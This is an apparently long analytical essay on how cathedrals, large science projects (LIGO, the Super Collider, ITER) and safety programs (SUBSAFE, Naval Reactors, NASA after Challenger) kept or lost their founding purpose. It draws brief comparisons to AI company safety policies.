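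Some of the knowledge the builders needed was never in the models. The nave needed vaults in the traditional Catalan style, and few people still knew how to build them. Jordi Faulí, the current chief architect, told Gayne that the project was lucky to find old workers who could teach young ones, and that it eventually had nine teams of old and young workers. If the money for the vaults had come twenty years later, there might have been nobody left to teach the craft, even if the project had the right equations.

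### Is it still Gaudí's church?

In 1965 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* published a letter calling for work on Gaudí's church to stop, signed by well-known architects, artists and writers including Le Corbusier, Alvar Aalto and Joan Miró. First Things' *Gaudi’s Barcelona Catechism* describes objections based on Modernist ideas about cities and beauty, and a wish to leave the building as it was at Gaudí's death, as a monument to him. The church's patrons replied that it was never supposed to be an homage to Gaudí, according to the design podcast 99% Invisible.

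The two sides disagreed about whose intent counted. Everything built after 1926 is suspect if the church is above all a work of art by Gaudí, but leaving it roofless as a monument to him would be the greater failure if it is the place of worship that Bocabella wanted. Gaudí's own conduct does not support strict fidelity. The art historian Barral i Altet (2001) observes in *Reflexions sobre la Sagrada Família de Barcelona* that Gaudí gradually turned his predecessor's project into almost a different one.

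One of the signatories, the sculptor Josep Maria Subirachs, later agreed to carve the figures for the Passion façade and began work in the late 1980s. His figures are stark, angular and clearly different from Gaudí's. Apollo's *Finishing the Sagrada Família* criticizes them and repeats a comparison with heavy-metal record sleeves, but finds an unfailing logic in Gaudí's geometry. This is roughly what one would expect, because Gaudí's system determined the form of a column or a window, but he left no such rules for faces. Another early opponent, Oscar Tusquets, had helped to instigate the letter as a student but later decided that the signatories had been very mistaken, according to Urbanophile.

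Even people who have worked on the church disagree about what Gaudí would have wanted. Its builders now use stone-cutting robots and prefabricated panels in which steel bars hold the stone under tension. In Ara's *From sandbags to NASA's 'software'* (2026), Faulí calls Gaudí an innovator in structure, construction and materials, and the basilica's head of technology says the team has inherited his drive to innovate. Burry told Gayne that Gaudí believed in innovation in design but not in construction. Ara reports that Gaudí used concrete on the top of a tower late in his life, which gives Faulí's view some support. But believing that Gaudí welcomed new construction methods also suits people who want to build quickly.

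### The Sagrada Família in 2026

Bocabella's rule that the church should live on alms slowed construction for about a century. Tourism then made the church rich. In its accounts for 2025, the Sagrada Família reported income of €134.5 million, all of it private and 96.9 percent from visitors. About half of its spending went on construction. The pandemic stopped both visits and construction in 2020, and the builders gave up their plan to finish by 2026.

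The builders have finished the exterior of the central tower. On February 20, 2026, they put the last piece of its cross in place at 172.5 meters, according to Sagrada Família's *Cross lands in sky above Barcelona*. An album from the late 1920s had given the height as 176 meters. Pope Leo XIV blessed the tower on June 10, the centenary of Gaudí's death. Four of the 18 towers are still missing, according to Domus' *The Sagrada Família seems finished* (2026), although some reports called this one the last. Ara's *These will be the great milestones of the Sagrada Familia until 2035* (2026) puts the church at 80 percent complete and expects work to end around 2035.

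Most of the remaining work is on the Glory façade, the main entrance, for which Gaudí left very little evidence. Burry's team handed over a design in 2016. Burry thought the smashed model was Gaudí's first attempt and tried to work out how Gaudí would have improved it. Colleagues were nervous about this and wanted to keep to the fragments. Burry told Gayne he would be surprised if the builders followed his version exactly.

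The sculptures, which are to show heaven, purgatory and hell, raise a similar problem. Three artists have submitted proposals. In November 2026 Cardinal Juan José Omella, who chaired the construction board, said that Gaudí's understanding of heaven and hell belonged to its time and that "today we have another concept", as quoted in InfoVaticana's *Omella, sobre el cielo y el infierno de Gaudí* (2026). His successor, Octavi Vilà, wants an unhurried decision that is as faithful to Gaudí as possible, according to Europa Press' *Omella pide no precipitarse con la propuesta de la fachada* (2026). A century after Gaudí's death, the board is openly discussing whether to revise the religious content of his design.

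Gaudí also planned a grand staircase across the street, where people now live. Domus gives an estimate of just over 200 affected homes. In September the basilica proposed moving the most important apartment building to a neighboring site. Catalan News' *Sagrada Família plans to build grand Glory Façade staircase* (2026) reports that the project's directors had reached agreements in principle but had no timetable and were waiting for the city council. Following the design would now burden neighbors who had no part in choosing it.

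### Cologne's drawing

Work on Cologne Cathedral stopped for longer than work on the Sagrada Família, but the builders who resumed it had better instructions. Construction began in 1248, and the choir was consecrated in 1322. Work stopped in the sixteenth century, as offerings from pilgrims and the sale of indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin) brought in less money. A wooden crane stood on the unfinished south tower until 1868.

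The medieval builders had left a parchment drawing of the west façade, about four meters high. It disappeared in the 1790s, when French troops occupied the city. One half turned up in Darmstadt in 1814 and the other in Paris in 1816. King Frederick William IV of Prussia laid a new foundation stone in 1842, and workers finished the two towers in 1880, following the drawing closely. A citizens' association raised about two-thirds of the money, partly through a lottery, and the Prussian state paid the rest.

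The drawing showed the builders what to build, but people in the nineteenth century paid for it out of enthusiasm for the Middle Ages and for German unity. A Catholic church became a national monument under Protestant kings, and during the celebrations of 1880 the archbishop was in exile because of a conflict with the Prussian government. The builders preserved the design of the west façade better than the church's original purpose. Some of the design had also been lost. The nineteenth-century architect Ernst Friedrich Zwirner had no medieval plan for the transept façades, so he designed them himself. He also built the roof frame of iron instead of wood.

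### Florence's oath

In 1367 Florence approved a model for its cathedral that had a dome wider than any built in Europe since antiquity and none of the external buttresses that held up northern cathedrals. Nobody knew how to build such a dome. According to a well-known story, the wardens in charge of construction still swore every year to follow the model.

The masonry may have done more than the oath to keep later builders to the design. Over the following decades, masons built an octagonal base to fit the approved dome, and after that any other plan would have meant demolishing much of the church. In 1418 the wardens held a competition for a way to build the dome. Filippo Brunelleschi built it between 1420 and 1436 without the enormous wooden framework that builders normally used to support an arch until it could stand by itself. The wool guild had managed the project since 1331, with help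 from city taxes, so the money did not depend on one patron's life.

The wardens of 1367 committed to a result but left the method open, so Brunelleschi could keep their commitment with a technique they had not imagined. Anthropic's early policy also promised safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build, but Anthropic may not be able to wait fifty years for a method, as the wardens could. Brunelleschi was secretive and left no full account of his technique, and historians still argue about how his masons kept each ring of bricks in place.

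### St Peter's and its successive architects

The builders of St Peter's in Rome changed its plan repeatedly, even though they had models, orders from popes and some of the best architects of the Renaissance. Donato Bramante designed a church shaped like a cross with four equal arms, and Pope Julius II laid the first stone in 1506. After Bramante died in 1514, Raphael proposed a long nave. Antonio da Sangallo spent years on a huge wooden model of another design. Michelangelo took over in 1546, rejected Sangallo's design as a departure from Bramante's, and tore down some of what Sangallo had built.

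In 1549 Pope Paul III ordered that nobody alter Michelangelo's design. But after Michelangelo died in 1564, Giacomo della Porta made the dome's outline steeper before it was completed in 1590. In 1607, under Pope Paul V, Carlo Maderno began adding the long nave after all. One pope's order could not bind a later pope, who had the same powers. The most lasting constraint on later architects was Bramante's four great piers, which they strengthened but did not move, and which determined the size of the dome.

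Maderno's nave served the purpose of the building at the expense of Michelangelo's design. It made room for large congregations and processions, and it covered the consecrated ground of the fourth-century church that the builders had demolished, but it also hides much of the dome from anyone standing close to the entrance. The way the building was funded had far larger consequences, because Pope Leo X paid for construction partly by selling indulgences, and Martin Luther's protest against them in 1517 helped to start the Reformation.

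### Rebuilding at Ise

Builders at the Ise shrine in Japan preserve its design by rebuilding the main halls about every twenty years. The halls are made of unpainted cypress with thatched roofs, and carpenters put up the new ones on an empty plot next to the old ones. The first rebuilding of the inner shrine was in 690 and the most recent in 2013, and the next is due in 2033. Other craftspeople remake the shrine's treasures, including its textiles and swords.

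At Ise, a carpenter can help rebuild the shrine as an apprentice in his twenties, a skilled worker in his forties and a supervisor in his sixties. Each generation works beside people who have done the job before and can measure the previous building, which stands nearby. This regular rebuilding keeps training new carpenters, whereas the Sagrada Família had to search for its old vault builders. In 1923 the shrine also began a 200-year program to grow its own cypress. Barcelona's builders ran short of their original stone when the local quarries closed.

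But the schedule depends on money. A national tax once paid for the work, but it failed as the central government lost control in the fifteenth century. The inner shrine went without a full rebuilding from 1462 to 1585, and the outer shrine from 1434 to 1563, so no carpenter could have worked on both sides of either gap. Buddhist nuns raised money to restart the cycle, and the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi later contributed. Since the state stopped supporting Shinto shrines in 1945, Ise has relied on its own funds and private donations.

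The builders of 1585 had written records, including a description of the shrine from 804, but they placed two treasure halls beside the main hall instead of behind it. Later carpenters copied the new arrangement until the nineteenth century, when the shrine returned to the old one. Regular practice can pass on a mistake as reliably as a skill, and it can continue after the reason for it is lost. No surviving early document explains why the shrine is rebuilt every twenty years, though people have suggested that the interval suits the life of the thatch, the training of carpenters or a belief in purity through renewal.

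## What happened to large scientific projects when founders left or money stopped?

LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detector, replaced its leaders twice and still achieved its founders' purpose. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, lost its funding, and a European laboratory did the most famous work planned for it. ITER, an international fusion reactor, gave up some of its goals to halve its cost. Governments took up all three projects in the 1980s, and each reached a crisis between 1993 and 1998. These projects are easier to judge than Gaudí's church, because whether a detector has found gravitational waves is less open to dispute than what Gaudí would have wanted.

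### LIGO's three founders

In 1916 Einstein predicted waves that stretch and squeeze space. Violent events, such as collisions of black holes, send them out. LIGO's founders wanted to detect these waves and then use them to study the universe. In 1972 Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out in detail how to detect them with a laser interferometer. This instrument splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down long arms at right angles, and recombines them after mirrors reflect them back. If a wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other, the brightness of the recombined light changes. Long arms help because a wave changes every length by the same fraction. A wave that changes lengths by one part in 10²¹ changes a four-kilometer arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ meters, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

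Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, wanted to observe black holes this way, and Caltech recruited the experimenter Ronald Drever from Glasgow. In 1983 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States, insisted that Caltech and MIT work together on a single design. Thorne called this a "shotgun marriage", according to Dietrich's *Realizing LIGO*, a 1998 article in Caltech's magazine. The three founders had to agree on every decision. Weiss wanted the light to bounce between many separate spots on large mirrors. Drever wanted it to bounce hundreds of times off the same spot, which allowed smaller mirrors but needed a much steadier laser. The NSF twice turned down their applications to build the full-scale detector.

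In 1986 a review panel endorsed the science but demanded a single director who could make decisions without consensus. Rochus Vogt, a former provost of Caltech, took over in 1987, chose Drever's optics and shut down some of MIT's research. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) counts the choice of optics among Vogt's important contributions. But Drever wanted to keep more options open, and he and Vogt fell out too. "We were funded to build an observatory, not to do independent research," Vogt said in 1996. Vogt dismissed Drever in 1992, according to a timeline by the sociologist Harry Collins on Caltech's website. Both men wanted to detect gravitational waves, but they fought over who should make the decisions and when to stop improving the design and start building.

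### A first detector that would probably find nothing

By 1983 LIGO's founders knew how sensitive the detector had to be. The surest source of gravitational waves was a pair of neutron stars (the dense remains of dead stars) spiraling into each other. To catch about ten such mergers a year, LIGO would have to detect them up to 150 megaparsecs (nearly 500 million light-years) away. Saulson (2019), in *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection*, recalls that the team had lost confidence in its plan by 1989. Its proposal to the NSF that year included a 5-watt laser instead of a 100-watt one, and a range of only 30 megaparsecs for these mergers.

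The number of mergers within range grows with the cube of the distance, so a fifth of the range means 1/125 of the mergers, or about one every twelve years on the 1983 estimate.

Vogt's team told the NSF that the first detector might find nothing. The proposal included one sensitivity curve for an "early detector" and another for an "advanced detector" that the team did not yet know how to build. The team wrote that the first would have "significant possibilities" of detecting waves and that a later one would "probably" detect them. Saulson, who had worked on the 1983 study as a young researcher, finds it remarkable that such an honest proposal was approved. Astronomers who wanted the money for telescopes used the poor odds to argue against LIGO. But because the team had been honest about those odds, finding nothing at first would not count as a broken promise.

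### How Barish took over LIGO

Vogt was good at persuading politicians. He once sat on the floor with Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana and drew curved space on the senator's coffee table. But he closed LIGO off from outsiders, as the aircraft maker Lockheed did with its secretive Skunk Works, and the project failed a technical review in 1992 and a management review in 1993. In early 1994 Caltech replaced him with Barry Barish, a particle physicist whose last big project had been the Super Collider.

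In Barish and Cohen (1998), an interview for Caltech's archives, Barish described taking over LIGO. He had asked for a month to study the project before deciding whether to accept the job. The staff gave him the 1989 proposal, and almost everything else was in people's heads and private filing cabinets. He concluded that the design had not changed in five years. LIGO still planned to use gas lasers, for example, although every rival had chosen solid-state ones. He would have liked to replace most of the staff, but nobody else knew the project, so he tried to keep them long enough to get the information from them. He later thought he had let some embittered people stay too long. Gary Sanders, his project manager, estimated in Sanders and Cohen (1998) that about 20 of the original 30 or 40 eventually left.

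Barish was describing a man whose job he had taken, so his account may be too harsh. Stan Whitcomb, who worked under both directors, told Dietrich that Vogt had led inexperienced scientists to a practical design. But Barish gave the interview before LIGO had taken any data, when he did not yet know whether it would succeed, and he said he was still "very much scared" of the next two years.

Some of the old staff, including Bob Spero, doubted that the newcomers understood the instrument. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) includes the transcript of a heated argument in 2000 in which Collins put Spero's doubts to Barish. Barish answered that Caltech's 40-meter prototype had already reduced the noise about as far as LIGO needed, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. He was right that this would be enough, since LIGO's first detectors reached their planned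 sensitivity in 2005.

The 1989 proposal already contained the plan for a first and then an advanced detector, although *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) credits Barish with it. He inherited the plan in that proposal, the one document he was given. It lacked an organization that could carry out the second stage, so he built one. In 1997 he founded a collaboration open to scientists from other universities, with Weiss as its first spokesperson, and within two years it had a credible design.

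LIGO's 1989 proposal called for a series of gradual improvements. Physicists on an outside committee privately warned that their field could support only one large upgrade, so the team planned to replace everything at once. It applied for the money in 2003, two years before the first detectors reached their planned sensitivity. Those detectors stopped in 2010 without finding any gravitational waves. On September 14, 2015, the upgraded detectors, Advanced LIGO, detected two black holes merging.

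LIGO kept Drever's optical scheme and its long vacuum tubes, but replaced its lasers, its mirrors and most of its early staff. In *Growing Pains*, Collins argues that its scientific goals also changed as the project grew. Weiss first thought of looking for waves from a pulsar, a spinning neutron star, but later plans concentrated on mergers. The broader aim, to detect gravitational waves and learn from them, stayed the same.

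LIGO is limited evidence about what happens when founders leave, because Weiss and Thorne gave up control but kept working on it for decades. Thorne told Spiropulu, a Caltech colleague, that LIGO's chances would have been much smaller if it had not deliberately become "big science". The NSF also kept the same person, Richard Isaacson, responsible for its gravitational research from 1973 to 2002.

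### The Superconducting Super Collider

The physicists behind the Super Collider wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass, and to keep the United States ahead in their field. Their machine was designed to smash protons together at 40 trillion electronvolts, nearly three times the energy of the later Large Hadron Collider near Geneva.

The project changed leaders before construction began. Maury Tigner had led the design group, but in 1989 the university consortium in charge chose Roy Schwitters of Harvard as director, and Tigner left. The Department of Energy, under a retired admiral, then sent in managers with experience of military projects. Physicists were used to running their own laboratories and resented the supervision, while officials doubted that professors could control a budget of billions. Schwitters complained publicly of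 "the revenge of the C students". In *Tunnel Visions*, their history of the project, Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb blame its failure on several connected problems, including management, cost overruns and a lack of foreign money. They also ask whether academic scientists and their government overseers can manage something so large.

The cost estimates kept rising:

- An early estimate was a little over $4 billion, according to AIP (1993), the American Institute of Physics.
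- In 1989 it was $5.9 billion, and a senior official said that the government would build the collider for that sum or not at all.
- A later estimate was $8.25 billion.
- By 1993 it was nearly $11 billion, according to speakers at a meeting of the American Physical Society.

Inflation and changes in what the estimates covered account for some of the increase. Another major reason was that the designers widened the opening in the magnets after Congress had seen the plans. This made the beam less likely to stray into the magnets, but it raised the cost of the ring, which needed thousands of them.

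Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993. The federal government and Texas had spent over $2 billion, and contractors had dug 22.5 kilometers of the planned 87-kilometer tunnel. Robinson puts the lost work at 10,000 person-years in *The great high-energy write-off* (2015). Sanders estimates that a tenth of America's experimental particle physicists had to leave the field.

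The Super Collider's designers made it more expensive as money became scarcer. In 1990 an advisory panel considered a lower energy but recommended keeping 40 TeV, because nobody knew how heavy the Higgs boson was and a weaker machine might have missed it. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory in Geneva, found the particle in 2012 at only 8 TeV. *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office report, had listed joining CERN's project as an option. The search for the Higgs continued without the Super Collider, but the project's aim of American leadership was not met.

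### ITER at half the price

Fusion reactors heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join and release energy. Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States started ITER in the mid-1980s to show that fusion could be a practical source of power. In 1992 they set detailed technical objectives. The most ambitious was ignition, the point at which the fuel stays hot without outside heating.

Most of the politicians who started ITER had left office by 1998, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. But Robert Aymar, director since 1994, led the work on both the expensive design and the cheaper one, so a change of director does not explain the redesign.

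The 1998 design for the ITER fusion reactor met its technical objectives within the original cost target, and the partners judged it technically sound, according to Europhysics News (1998). But they could no longer afford it. Parker, a fusion researcher at MIT, wrote that the price had become an "insurmountable barrier", although the partners still believed in the original goals. The United States withdrew in 1999 and came back in 2003.

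The partners asked a working group to propose lower technical objectives that would cut the cost but still meet the "overall programmatic objective", as Kishimoto and Pinkau, in *Report of the ITER Special Working Group on Task #2*, describe their instructions. The main changes were as follows:

| | 1998 design | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Show that fusion power is feasible | Unchanged |
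| Heating | Ignition | Q of at least 10, without ruling out ignition |
| Length of a pulse | About 1,000 seconds | 300 to 500 seconds |
| Technology | Test modules that make tritium, a fuel | Unchanged |
| Target cost | Full price | About half |

Q is the fusion power divided by the heating power that operators supply from outside. At ignition they supply none, so Q is infinite. After the cut from ignition to a Q of 10, scientists could still study fuel that mostly heats itself, as the fuel in a power plant would have to. A fifth of the fusion energy goes to helium nuclei that stay in the fuel and heat it, so fusion supplies Q/(Q + 5) of the heating, or two-thirds at a Q of 10.

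The engineers also saved money by reducing technical margins, according to ITER's report on the new design. A margin is spare capability in case the physicists' predictions are slightly wrong. Margins are tempting to cut because they aren't needed until something goes wrong.

ITER's partners kept their purpose through the redesign but have not yet achieved it. Construction costs grew to several times the estimate, and under a schedule its managers announced in 2024, the reactor will not begin experiments with its full fuel mixture until 2039.

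### Changing the method to save the purpose

ITER's partners wrote down their overall purpose separately from their technical objectives, years before they had to make cuts. When money ran short, they could argue about ignition without reopening the question of why they wanted a reactor. Karnofsky, by contrast, presented his list of the founding goals of Anthropic's policy together with the change he was using it to defend.

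People can use a broadly worded purpose to justify almost any cut, though. Even a much weaker reactor might have taught scientists something about whether fusion is feasible. ITER's partners limited this risk by agreeing on a new minimum, a Q of 10, before the engineers began the redesign.

LIGO's founders protected their purpose by dividing the work into stages. Staging only works if the first stage is useful without the second. LIGO's first detectors were a working observatory, but the Super Collider would have been of little use until it was nearly complete, because half a ring of magnets produces no collisions. The Large Hadron Collider was in effect a second stage too, because CERN built it in a tunnel dug for an earlier machine.

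Stages also give funders a natural point to stop. LIGO reduced that risk by admitting from the start that its first detectors might find nothing, and by applying for funding for the second set before the first had finished.

### Did politics and money decide everything?

Perhaps these plans mattered little, and LIGO survived because it was cheap and had powerful political supporters. Senator Johnston championed both LIGO and the Super Collider but could save only LIGO. By 1998, LIGO's total cost was $371 million, about a thirtieth of the collider's last estimate. One of its two sites was in Johnston's state, Louisiana, and the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee from 1995, a member of the other party, was also from Louisiana. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which changed the government's priorities for science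 and increased the pressure to cut deficits. Without a Soviet rival, it was harder to justify an expensive machine by national prestige.

Better management of ITER could not have prevented its partners' shortage of money. Politics explains much of the Super Collider's fate, but not LIGO's crisis. Congress had already approved LIGO when, according to Sanders, the NSF told Congress to withhold that year's $35 million. Barish blamed the two failed reviews. The NSF released the construction money after he and Sanders reworked the budget, the schedule and parts of the design, even though their version cost more than Vogt's.

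The political and management explanations also partly overlap. The Super Collider's rising cost estimates were its congressional opponents' best argument, and the project's own decisions caused some of the increase. Sanders worked on both the Super Collider and LIGO. He thought the Super Collider laboratory, the Department of Energy and Congress had never fully supported what they had agreed to build, whereas Caltech and the NSF both wanted LIGO to succeed. He therefore decided never again to join an experiment if the agreement behind it was unlikely to last until the work was finished.

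## Why did some safety programs outlive their founders while others decayed?

Safety programs have lasted best where the people responsible for safety could stop the work and did not depend on the managers running it for funding. Two US Navy programs, SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, worked this way and stayed effective for decades after their founders left. NASA promised similar reforms after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but it never fully carried them out, and it lost Columbia in 2003.

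Success is harder to recognize in a safety program than at LIGO, where it meant detecting a gravitational wave. A safety program succeeds by preventing accidents, but a failing one may also go years without an accident. A new leader who sees such a record may conclude that the safeguards work, or that they are unnecessary.

### The loss of USS Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, and all 129 people on board died. The Navy does not know the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress its best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could normally have surfaced by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed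 air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them. (Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustics analyst, has argued that an electrical failure came first.)

The shipyard had already found defects in Thresher's piping. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the yard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. But the inspectors had to work without delaying the ship, so they left most of the joints untested.

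### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy started SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. Its purpose is to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if water gets in. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and reactors, and SUBSAFE's staff are not responsible for whether a submarine completes its mission. This narrow purpose is easy to teach to newcomers and gives managers little room to trade one goal against another.

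Engineers mark on diagrams which parts of a submarine keep water out or help it surface. Anyone who works on these parts must record what they did and sign for it. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and keeps them for the life of the submarine. Sullivan says it will not certify a submarine without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A successor therefore never has to rely on a retired welder's reputation.

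Records can look complete and still be false, though. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for steel castings that shipbuilders used in Navy submarines. The metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021.

Before a submarine goes to sea, three separate offices must agree that it is safe. The program manager, who answers for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Each can stop the certification until someone resolves a problem. A program manager who is running late cannot relax a requirement, because only the technical authority can do that.

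The auditors check individual submarines, shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's own headquarters. Every year, staff study the loss of Thresher. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and their trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Many designers and senior managers go to sea on a submarine's first trials, which gives them a personal reason to care about the joints.

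The Navy changed SUBSAFE's original criteria 37 times in 11 years before collecting them in a manual in 1974, but the program's purpose stayed the same throughout.

### Does the record show that SUBSAFE works?

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It lost one in the next four decades, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had not certified Scorpion under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes the program would not have prevented. Experts still dispute what sank it. Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired the program's oversight committee, counted no losses of certified submarines in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

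The Navy had postponed some of the SUBSAFE work on Scorpion to get the submarine back to sea sooner. Although it is fair not to count Scorpion as a failure of SUBSAFE's rules, the postponement shows that the Navy was again putting its schedule ahead of a safety measure only five years after Thresher.

The figures also make the improvement look larger than it was. Thirteen of the 16 losses happened before the end of the Second World War, in much more primitive submarines. From 1945 to 1963 the Navy lost three: one after battery explosions and a fire, one after a collision, and Thresher. Only the loss of Thresher closely resembles what SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. If such sinkings had continued at one every 18 years, the chance of none in the next 50 years would have been about 6 percent. The record is encouraging, but it does not prove much by itself because a rate based on a single sinking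 is very uncertain.

SUBSAFE's response to its own decay is better evidence. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of the whole program, although it had not lost a certified submarine. The next year it set up the safety office as an independent organization. Auditors found discrepancies, and several certified components failed or caused incidents. A group of senior engineers then concluded that past success had made people complacent, and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

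SUBSAFE had drifted by about 20 years after the accident, when many of the people who remembered it had probably retired. The Navy noticed and tightened the program before a submarine sank. The review had started before the loss of Challenger in January 1986, which made the work more urgent. Sullivan was defending his own program, which makes his account of its complacency more believable. In a 2019 lecture reported by NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, he described the problem as a recurring cycle in which people grow complacent until the next tragedy.

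### Naval Reactors after Rickover

Admiral Hyman Rickover led the development of the first nuclear submarine and ran Naval Reactors, the Navy's reactor program, for more than 30 years. He personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. Navy Secretary John Lehman forced him to retire in January 1982, at age 82. His supporters had good reason to worry about the future of a program that one man had controlled for so long.

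President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982. Its stated aim, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1982), was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. It contained several protections:

- The director serves for eight years, unless the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy both agree to end or extend the term. Most admirals move to a new post within a few years, often before they see the results of their decisions.
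- The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, so a Navy secretary cannot simply give the job to a loyal outsider.
- One person runs the program in both departments and has direct access to both secretaries. An official in between cannot easily keep bad news from them.
- The director supervises training and must agree to the selection and assignment of the people who operate the reactors. Rickover's successors therefore kept much of his power to choose who would carry on the work.

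A later president could have revoked the order with a signature. In October 1984 Congress prevented this by providing that the order "shall remain in force until changed by law", as Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) records. Congress later made the director a deputy administrator of a new nuclear agency but kept the order in force, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*. Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. Chapter 601* shows that Congress enacted it again in December 2025, as part of the main body of military law.

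The eight-year term has mostly held. Of the six directors who have left the post since Rickover, four served about eight years. Kinnaird McKee, the first, served almost seven, and John Richardson left after less than three to lead the whole Navy.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) credits Naval Reactors with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident and notes that the program documents the history of the rationale for every technical requirement. When Barish took over LIGO, he had to get much of that kind of information from people who disliked him.

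Rickover's training of officers and engineers is another plausible reason for this record, besides the order. By 1982 he had been training them for three decades, and the Navy chose his successors from among them. But control over training doesn't guarantee that it works. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at a reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been cheating on qualification exams for at least seven years. It found out because a sailor who could have had the answers reported the cheating.

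### The NASA safety office that never became independent

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because hot gas leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of its booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that NASA's safety staff had been silent while the problem grew. It recommended a safety office with enough staff, direct authority over safety throughout NASA, and independence from the programs it oversaw.

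NASA created the office in July 1986 but left out the parts that would have given it power. Each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got most of its money from the programs it was supposed to check. In 1990 Congress's auditors told NASA to fund safety centrally, but NASA did not. A 1999 review found that the safety organization was not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force found that nobody in the organization could halt a critical part of a mission.

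By then a program could decide how much safety work to "buy" from a center, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board put it. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of work they had overseen themselves. NASA nevertheless told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The reform had survived mostly on paper, and the safety staff at meetings during Columbia's last flight were again largely silent.

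### Fewer people and less money

Other safeguards did exist for a while after Challenger, and NASA's leaders later removed them. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, partly because NASA used it to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also reports how many people worked on the Shuttle:

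| | 1993 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 |

In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended less oversight by NASA and a smaller safety organization, and said neither change would reduce safety. NASA's outside safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The next year NASA gave one private company responsibility for most Shuttle operations, including many inspections. The panel reviewed the contract and found no unacceptable risk, so even a skeptical outside body could be reassured too early.

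NASA also reversed one of its main management reforms. After Challenger it had moved control of the Shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters, so that information about problems would reach senior managers. In 1996 the NASA administrator, Daniel Goldin, moved it back. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the program at headquarters, told him that this would restore the flawed structure from before the accident. Goldin heard his arguments several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

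Goldin decided openly and knew the reason for the rule, so this was not drift. Like Leike at OpenAI, O'Connor could explain a safeguard but had no power to keep it. It is uncertain how much the move itself contributed to the loss of Columbia, but the move removed an experienced critic from the program.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Most of the changes at NASA were less dramatic than O'Connor's resignation. In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how such changes can add up to an accident. He imagined work taking place in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization runs out of money; beyond the second, the workload is more than people can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen.

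Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid being overloaded. People make small adjustments every day and keep the ones that save money or effort. Over time, these adjustments move the work toward the boundary where accidents happen.

People notice the first two boundaries long before they cross them, because managers see the accounts every month and workers know when they are tired. The boundary of safe operation is much harder to see, especially if there are several layers of protection. Suppose two teams check a spacecraft independently and each misses one error in 100. Together they miss one in 10,000. If managers cut one team, a hundred times as many errors get through, but the remaining team still catches 99 percent of all errors. The managers may see only the savings for years.

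NASA had used nearly the same arrangement at the Kennedy Space Center, where a government team and a contractor's team checked each other's work. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton that ending it was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger.

Rasmussen's model fits the budget and staff cuts well, and it explains why NASA could make them without immediate harm. It fits the safety office less well, because NASA denied the office independence in 1986, before the cuts of the 1990s. The timing is also a slightly poor fit, because by 2000 NASA had stopped shrinking its workforce and begun to hire again, and the Shuttle's budget was rising slowly. The most likely explanation is that new money does not quickly replace experienced people.

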